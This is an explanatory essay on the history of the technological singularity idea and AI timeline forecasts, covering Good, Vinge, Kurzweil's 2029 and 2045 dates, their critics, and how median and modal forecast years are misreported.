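# Public fascination with AI timelines and the "singularity" narrative

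## What the singularity means and how AI timelines are stated

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and many of the people who adopted it have predicted a date. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as matching people at nearly all mental tasks. A person can expect human-level AI in 2035 without expecting a singularity to follow, and can also believe in a singularity without knowing when it will come.

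### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's window

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the human future is in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. His one-sentence paraphrase gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann discussed machines that build better machines separately, in lectures of 1949 excerpted by the blogger lukeprog in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He said that automata above a critical level of complexity could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process "can become explosive".

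The British statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

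Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. He first used it in this sense on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, then in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The same entry includes his 2001 explanation of how his view differed from von Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge thought this would be because technology would create something smarter than human.

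The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving sensible answers, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. *What is the Singularity?*, by the futurist John Smart (2001), notes that the equations of relativity likewise yield only infinities inside a black hole. Vinge meant that our models of the future fail in a similar way. People often credit him with calling the event a horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which light from inside cannot cross. In print he preferred other images, such as the "opaque wall across the future" that he thought science-fiction writers were running into, but he accepted the label. In a 2008 interview, later published in David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and gave the analogy of a goldfish, which could not understand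 what two people are doing when they hold an interview.

Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could see past the singularity, but that people could know something about the period leading up to it. "The runup to the event is not unknowable," he said in Ottinger (2011), *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*. His best-known attempt to date the event came in March 1993, in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

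The estimate rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought machines were ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, and that the machines of the day might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge said, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". He also considered routes to the singularity other than AI, including computer networks, closer links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind.

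### Three claims that share the word

By 2007 the term "singularity" had spread so widely that its meaning had become unclear. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the people who used it into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
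| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
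| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecaster is predicting what the horizon school considers unpredictable and assuming a steady pace where the explosion school expects a much faster one.

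The idea of accelerating change does not depend on the other two. In Ulam's account, von Neumann spoke only of acceleration. Smart expected technological change to become effectively instantaneous from a human point of view some 20 to 140 years after 2001. He rejected the idea that later events must be incomprehensible, though he added that people would have to enhance themselves to keep up. Kurzweil's dates also come from smooth curves. But an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it doubles at regular intervals and has a finite value on every date. For a curve to reach infinity on a definite date, each doubling must take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, then two, then one, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within sixteen years.

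The horizon claim also doesn't depend on the others. One machine much smarter than any person might be enough to make the future unpredictable, even if it never improved itself and other technology advanced slowly. The strong version, that nothing about such a future can be predicted, is harder to defend. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with chess, where knowing what move the computer Deep Blue would make requires playing at its level. But a spectator who can't predict a single move can still be fairly sure who will win. Vinge's own talk describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech, so he too predicted some features of that future. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, immediately objected in 1982 that someone taking part in the transition would find it smooth. "I intend to ride that curve," Vinge remembered him saying. The idea was debated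 more fully online in 1998.

Good's explosion requires only a machine good enough at design, not a history of acceleration. Whether it would run away depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off, which Good's argument leaves open. Yudkowsky's strong version requires an average of more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, including the first, and the process dies out. If it is above one, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. Smarter machines raise the average, but the growing difficulty of each further step lowers it, so believers and sceptics can both accept Good's reasoning and still disagree about the outcome.

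Nor must an explosion be sudden. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, since it only requires training new models, and chip production the longest, because somebody has to build factories. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" and still predicts a slow takeoff, according to an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion, and a hard takeoff?* ("Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.)

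The confusion continues. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and at the same time described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was making a claim about accelerating change, but a listener who has Vinge in mind will think he meant something much larger.

### The milestones that people put dates on

Most current timelines give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The paper adds that people now use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable systems.

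Defining AGI as AI that "matches people" leaves open which people and which tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this the decisive weakness of such definitions, since whoever claims success can quietly choose a favourable comparison. To make the term more precise, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and adapt psychological tests across ten areas of cognition. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. People would still disagree about whether a machine that beat half of that sample on everything was good enough to count as AGI.

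Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine fits this definition. Vinge thought that speed alone would produce only a weak form of superintelligence, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers any system with that effect, however it works. Forecasters often interpret a change of that size as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

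A predicted date can shift by decades depending on the exact target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine better than people at every task ought to be able to do every job, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions. The review also separates the moment a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from its wide use and from its measurable effect on society. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first adoption. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030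 and an economist who sees no great effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

### Median year and modal year

Even for a fixed milestone, a timeline is properly a spread of probabilities over years. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved to a median of 2040 and a 15% chance by 2030, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can be far from the median.

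| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, thinly spread, or never | 45% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year at 20%. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. A newspaper that prints "AGI in 2027, expert says" is reporting a date that the expert thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. If it prints only 2030, it leaves out the 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and the nearly half of the probability that falls after 2030.

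The mean is an even worse summary. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups of researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, the median answer for the 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2073. Respondents could not choose a year in the past but could choose one as late as 5000, and a few distant answers raised the mean.

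A forecaster's median date can also move later without any change of opinion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 35% chance of arrival from 2028 through 2030. If 2027 ends without an arrival, the forecaster rules out that year and scales up the remaining probabilities. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 55% to 35 out of 80, or 44%, which moves the median past 2030, although the forecaster has learned only that the arrival did not happen in 2027.

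*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, shows the mix-up in practice. A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published it in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Newspapers later compared the 2027 in the title with the team's newer medians, and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become. The team responded with the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists Kokotajlo's medians by date.

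### Forecasts and narratives

A forecast names an event and a date, usually with a probability, so other people can grade it once the date has passed. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The invented forecaster's 20% for 2027 would score 0.04 if AGI didn't arrive that year and 0.64 if it did. A lower total over many forecasts means a better record. Vinge's window is also a forecast, though a rough one, and people can check it at the end of 2030 if they agree on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence.

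A narrative is a story with a direction, a turning point and a role for the listener. Vinge's talk has all three: technology accelerates, the human era ends, and "we are the initiators", free to set the conditions under which the change begins. Good gave his readers a role by saying that their survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A missed date doesn't refute this kind of story, because the teller can change the date and keep the rest. The story also spreads more easily than the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky complained of people who read a blog post about a newspaper article on the singularity, come away with none of the three theses, and conclude that some nerds have founded a religion.

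Scenarios such as *AI 2027* fall between the two. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when each is improbable. A story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 35% chance of happening as told, however vivid and easy to remember it is. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, as a contingency worth preparing for even without agreement on the odds.

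## Kurzweil's argument and his dates of 2029 and 2045

The best-known date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029. He bases both dates on one argument about the growth of technology. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with machines smarter than people, and Kurzweil later said he had found it hard to see past that point. He gave the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and added 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

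Kurzweil began studying trends in computers, communications and other fields to time his own business projects. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their product, even when it works. He then extended the same trends decades further.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil's central claim is the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts with a single method, such as making chips faster by shrinking their transistors. The method improves slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again as it approaches a physical limit, so a graph of its performance looks like a stretched letter S. By then engineers are working on another method, with better tools than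 their predecessors had, and it starts its own S-curve from a higher level. Joined end to end, the S-curves form a line that keeps rising exponentially even after each method reaches its limit.

His main evidence is the price of computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and thought that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis rises in multiples of ten, but his line bent upward because the growth was speeding up. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three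 years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

He explains the bend with a mathematical model in which W is people's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. This gives dW/dt = kW, whose solution is an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time. To get the bend he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. (The formula he prints for it has the square of time in the exponent and grows more slowly than a double exponential, but the equation's solution is a double exponential.) In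 this model the bend would disappear if spending stopped growing.

Kurzweil then extends the claim from computers to technology in general, estimating that its overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. A rate that doubles every decade is 1,024 times as high after a century, and that century contains nearly 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate. Because he thought the doubling time was shrinking, he put the figure for the twenty-first century at about 20,000 years. This claim is weaker than the one about computing because progress, unlike calculations per second, has no agreed unit. He supports it with curves for DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the number of computers on the internet. A LessWrong post, *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, complains that he picked favourable examples. When a reader there asked for three counterexamples, the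 reply pointed to transport, which stagnated after decades of very rapid progress.

People extrapolated this way before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. He later concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

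### Turning the curve into a date

To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain. He put it at 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second for each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. The power of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race, would cost $1,000 around 2049. In the 2005 book he used a lower estimate for the brain, 10^16, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020.

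Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the comparison between neurons and transistors "very crude" in The Technium, his online book. Kurzweil acknowledged that other estimates were higher or lower than his, but replied that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. If the brain does 1,000 times as much computation as he thought, ten doublings of computing power, a 1,024-fold increase, would make up the difference. At 1.2 years per doubling, about the pace of his fitted curve in 2001, that would delay the date by only 12 years.

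| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay at 1.2 years each | Delay at 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 24 years | 40 years |
| 10 billion | 33 | 40 years | 66 years |

The last row shows the shortfall that a minority suspected at the 1992 workshop Vinge described. Starting in 1992, 33 doublings at 1.2 years each would take until 2032.

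The date depends heavily on how fast the doublings come. Kurzweil's formula gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2001, which is 22 doublings short of his figure for the brain. At a steady 1.2 years per doubling, $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain in 2027 or 2028, but at two years per doubling it takes until 2045. A modest change of pace therefore moves the date more than a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would. David Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion some two decades later. That 4,000-fold gain amounts to twelve doublings, averaging roughly twenty months each, and they did not keep getting shorter in the way the double exponential requires.

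The calculation also assumes that hardware decides the date. It gives the year in which somebody can buy as many calculations as a brain performs, but people may not know by then what to calculate. If that knowledge takes another thirty years to find, an error in the brain estimate hardly matters, because the computers will be ready long before the programs. Kurzweil's curve measures only hardware, although he called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that software was even more important.

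### What he predicts for 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He has also made a broader prediction, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), of an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by the same year. This is much harder to achieve, because a machine could pass the Turing test and still be unable to do physical work such as mending a roof.

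Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come in 2045, when people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines they have built. The prices in the 2001 essay show how such a number can arise. If $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains in the late 2040s, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much.

But nothing on the curve marks out that year. Kurzweil agrees that growth stays finite and that the curve has no mathematical break. He chose the threshold of a billion. With a threshold of a million, the singularity would come ten doublings sooner, which is seven years on his accelerating curve, or twelve if each doubling takes a steady 1.2 years. Kelly made a related criticism in "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the metaphor refers to a black hole's event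 horizon, where densities are finite, and not to a point of infinity. This is close to Vinge's meaning of the word, but Kurzweil is much more confident than Vinge that people can say something about what comes after the singularity. He expects the new intelligence to remain part of human civilisation, and most of that civilisation's thinking to become nonbiological.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. In a passage quoted by Human Life Review, Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to extend the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people "millions of times" the computing power they were born with. That is a smaller multiple than a billion, but the idea of a merger is the same. He also returns to the 2005 book's six stages in the history of the universe, from physics and chemistry to a cosmos full of intelligence. Honigmann describes parts of the new book as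 a "victory lap" on the earlier predictions, and observes that Kurzweil, who seemed wildly over-optimistic twenty years ago, now looks conservative beside much of Silicon Valley.

### Modis and the middle of the S-curve

A journal asked Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, and four other members of its editorial board to review the 2005 book. Modis and Kurzweil agree that single technologies follow S-curves. But in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that successive S-curves together must follow a larger S-curve, and that Kurzweil mistakes the lower half of this larger curve for an endless exponential.

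The simplest S-curve, the logistic, describes something that grows at a speed proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field are the usual example. While there are few of them, the room left hardly changes, and their numbers rise exponentially. As the field fills, growth slows and then stops. At 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% above the S-curve, and the two are easy to confuse when the data are noisy. At 50%, the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. American oil production looked exponential from 1859 until 1951, when it had reached about a fifth of the ceiling that Modis fitted to it.

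Modis concludes that by the time growth begins to affect society seriously, it has reached between 7% and 13% of its ceiling, so it can increase at most about fourteenfold before it stops. He applied this limit to every trend that might contribute to a singularity by the middle of the century. Computing has already exceeded this limit, since at the average pace in Honigmann's figures, the computing power a dollar buys grew more than a hundredfold in the twelve years after Modis wrote.

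The early part of an S-curve reveals very little about its ceiling. As long as the data still fit an exponential, the ceiling may be ten times or a billion times the present level. This is also a problem for Kurzweil, since a good exponential fit over a hundred years can't show that growth will last another forty. According to Fisher and Severini, he replied to Modis that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. He grants that physics limits computing but does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century. Tyler Emerson, who defended the book in an online discussion in 2005, cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. That removes one possible obstacle, but it doesn't show whether engineers will find a way to build such machines or whether anyone will want to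 pay for them.

Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to place a ceiling. His curve for AIDS in the United States, fitted to data up to 1988, predicted that the disease would level off at about 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures followed it until the mid-1990s. His forecast for the internet was poor. In 2005 he said that American use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to only 33% within ten years. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92% and still rising. Modis had allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth, but that makes his forecast hard to distinguish from Kurzweil's cascade. Modis also knew that a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, while forecasters of computing have no such limit to work with.

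### The choice of milestones

Early in the 2005 book, Kurzweil shows a chart on which the major turning points of history, from the origin of life to the computer, come at ever shorter intervals. The chart makes acceleration look like a law of nature much older than the microchip. Modis, who collected the data, openly acknowledges their weaknesses. He used fifteen timelines, of which only twelve were independent. One had no dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. He grouped 302 events into 28 clusters, which he treated as equally important.

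Memory alone might produce the same pattern. People recall many recent events and few distant ones, whatever the true rate of change. Someone who lists one great event from the last ten years, one from the ninety years before that and one from the nine hundred years before that will chart an acceleration even if nothing has sped up. Modis illustrates the bias with a woman who told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He doubts that people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. In later work he answered his own objection. He argued that the greatest milestones probably survive in memory, and that the last few centuries, which largely determine his forecasts, are too recent for people to have forgotten any.

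An exponential and an S-curve fit his milestones about equally well. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Because the gaps shrink by about half each time, change would become infinite around 2022 or 2023, a true mathematical singularity more than twenty years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. The S-curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078.

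Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone. That is ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential predicted. He still believes the pace of change is at its peak, and expects the next milestone of this importance between 2050 and 2052. But his method has no rule for deciding in advance what qualifies as a milestone, so a forecaster who counted the smartphone or gene editing would get a different curve. Kurzweil's case is stronger without the milestones, because the charts of computing power don't have this problem.

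### Will people keep buying?

The feedback loop can speed up only if spending on computing keeps growing, and falling research productivity may be another reason spending has to grow. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which estimates that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. If so, research effort has to double about every thirteen years just to keep progress steady. Progress can still be exponential under those conditions, but someone has to fund the additional research.

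The Australian economist John Quiggin posted *Singularity draft review* (2005) on the group blog Crooked Timber, as John Q, when Kurzweil's book came out. He noted that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Computing and communications had changed enormously, but transport had barely changed, and in his view recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the Pill. He thought only the appeal to Moore's law deserved to be taken seriously, and he examined the demand side by asking how its continuation would affect the economy.

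The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to a fall in price. With an elasticity of one, halving the price doubles the quantity bought, and total spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.2, each halving raises spending by about 15%, and ten halvings quadruple it. Computing's share of the economy rises, and the economy begins to grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law. If the elasticity is 0.8, ten halvings cut spending to a quarter. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on much as before. Steady growth of about 3% a year, with computing's share roughly constant, requires an elasticity very close to one, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

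Quiggin judged the true figure to be slightly above one. He suggested that it might stay near one because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power. He was "unconvinced that the Singularity is near", but unlike most critics he did not rule out a burst of growth that would make ordinary economic calculations irrelevant.

Quiggin (2026) republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He remarks that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the claims people were now making about AI. The argument about demand does not support a 20-year estimate, because it concerns how much people will spend on computing and not how capable the machines will become. Quiggin applies the argument more carefully in the new preface to a second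 reposting in November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He suggests there that AI might transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely alone, in which case most of the money now going into giant data centres will be lost. He found this "a bit more plausible" than a takeover of the economy by superintelligent agents, and added that no one can tell for sure. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 could therefore come true while the economy still grows at an ordinary rate.

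### Software and the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises his view that people could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045, he argued, would require a massive acceleration of science. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it. Linden argued that scanners may improve exponentially while understanding grows only linearly.

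Kurzweil had answered in the 2001 essay that the most promising route was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would begin by slicing and scanning frozen brains, and by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living brains and record every relevant detail. He saw no need for each machine to learn from the beginning, because its owner could copy what another machine had already learned. His research team had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then download the result in seconds. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he also answered critics at the 2009 Singularity Summit by listing things that computers now did but that people had once said they could not do.

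The essay also mentions training large neural networks and having them read all the world's literature, and today's leading AI systems owe much more to that approach than to brain scans. Engineers built them without the detailed understanding of the brain that Linden thought would take so long, and without the scanning robots that Kurzweil relied on. Kurzweil was right that cheap hardware would matter a great deal, because training uses enormous amounts of computing. But his calculation covers only the cost of running a brain's worth of computation. Training a system first may require far more than $1,000 worth of hardware.

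### Why the message travelled

Good and Vinge had described a future with smarter machines. Kurzweil gave it a year, which fits in a headline and lets people work out how old they will be. A reader who was 40 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out will be 80 in 2045. Kurzweil promised such readers that medicine would extend their lives until tiny robots in the bloodstream could maintain their bodies, and that they might eventually move their minds into computers and never die. He followed the plan himself, taking a vast range of supplements every day, and said they had kept his biological age at about 40 for fifteen years. Quiggin lost confidence in him because of that claim. Other critics compared his promises to religious ones.

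The charts made the dates look like measurements. Kurzweil also explained why sensible people would disagree with them. Most of us, he says, judge the future by the pace of the recent past, and exponential growth looks flat until it is suddenly enormous. When the internet grew from 20,000 computers to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, few people noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and everyone noticed. He tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and double the amount on each square after that, until the debt exceeds all the rice in the empire. Computing in 2001, he writes, had just passed the middle of the board. The story corrects a real mistake, but a believer can also use it to dismiss every objection as a failure to understand exponentials.

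Kurzweil's record as an inventor made people more willing to listen. The biographical note to his *Scientific American* article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, credits his teams with a pioneering machine that read print aloud, the first software to recognise text in any font, and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition system. He was also a showman, and the 2001 essay opens by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it. The profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001) says that his 1999 best-seller had revived a debate about machine intelligence that had long languished. His readers included a future founder of DeepMind.

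Kurzweil's dates have spread more widely than the calculation behind them. In November 2026 the Croatian newspaper *Glas Slavonije* reprinted a *Popular Mechanics* article as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"; Orf, 2026). According to the article, Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, once technology could perform a trillion operations per second. Kurzweil's essay gives a figure 20,000 times higher for a single brain.

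## Mailing lists, conferences and the first donors, 1991–2013

Kurzweil brought the singularity to the general public through books. A much smaller group had been arguing about it by email since 1991, when the Extropians started a mailing list. Extropians hoped that technology would overcome ageing, death and most other limits of human life. Their best-known thinker was the philosopher Max More. Also in 1991, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about safely.

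Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the public archive has little from before 1998, so it is hard to say who on the list first had which idea. By 1998 the people arguing there included Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager who had written the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996.

### The debate of September 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians list for two weeks in September. In his announcement, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson passed on Vinge's warning that he was teaching and expected his replies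 to be slow or brief.

The invitations went beyond the list's regulars to I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. None of these five commented. The thirteen people who did, including Hanson, were mostly science-fiction writers and people who already hoped technology would transform human beings. Vinge noted that most people he talked to doubted a machine could ever match a human mind, while this group largely accepted that one could and attacked his claim that nobody could know what came afterwards.

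Vinge and Hanson also disagreed about speed. Vinge argued by analogy that people solve problems much faster than evolution does because they can try things out in their heads, and that machines running such simulations faster than brains might produce a similar jump. Hanson replied that the problems get harder too. To illustrate, suppose an engineer makes herself 1% smarter in a year, which lets her make the next 1% improvement in slightly less time. If every step is equally hard, infinitely many steps fit into 101 years. If each step is 2% harder than the last, every improvement takes longer than the one before and there is no explosion. Hanson thought real progress looked more like the second case. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

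Max More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He doubted that even a very clever machine could change the world overnight, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He also pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made anyone much smarter, so a human-level machine might not do so quickly either.

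Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, defended Vinge by suggesting that computers had not yet made much difference because they still did a tiny share of the world's thinking. Once they did most of it, the old relationship between computing and economic growth might no longer hold. Hanson granted the possibility and worked out that if computing power kept growing at its existing rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years. That would be extraordinary, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. In his essay of that year, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he modelled growth since 10,000 BC and placed a switch to much faster growth roughly a century and a half away.

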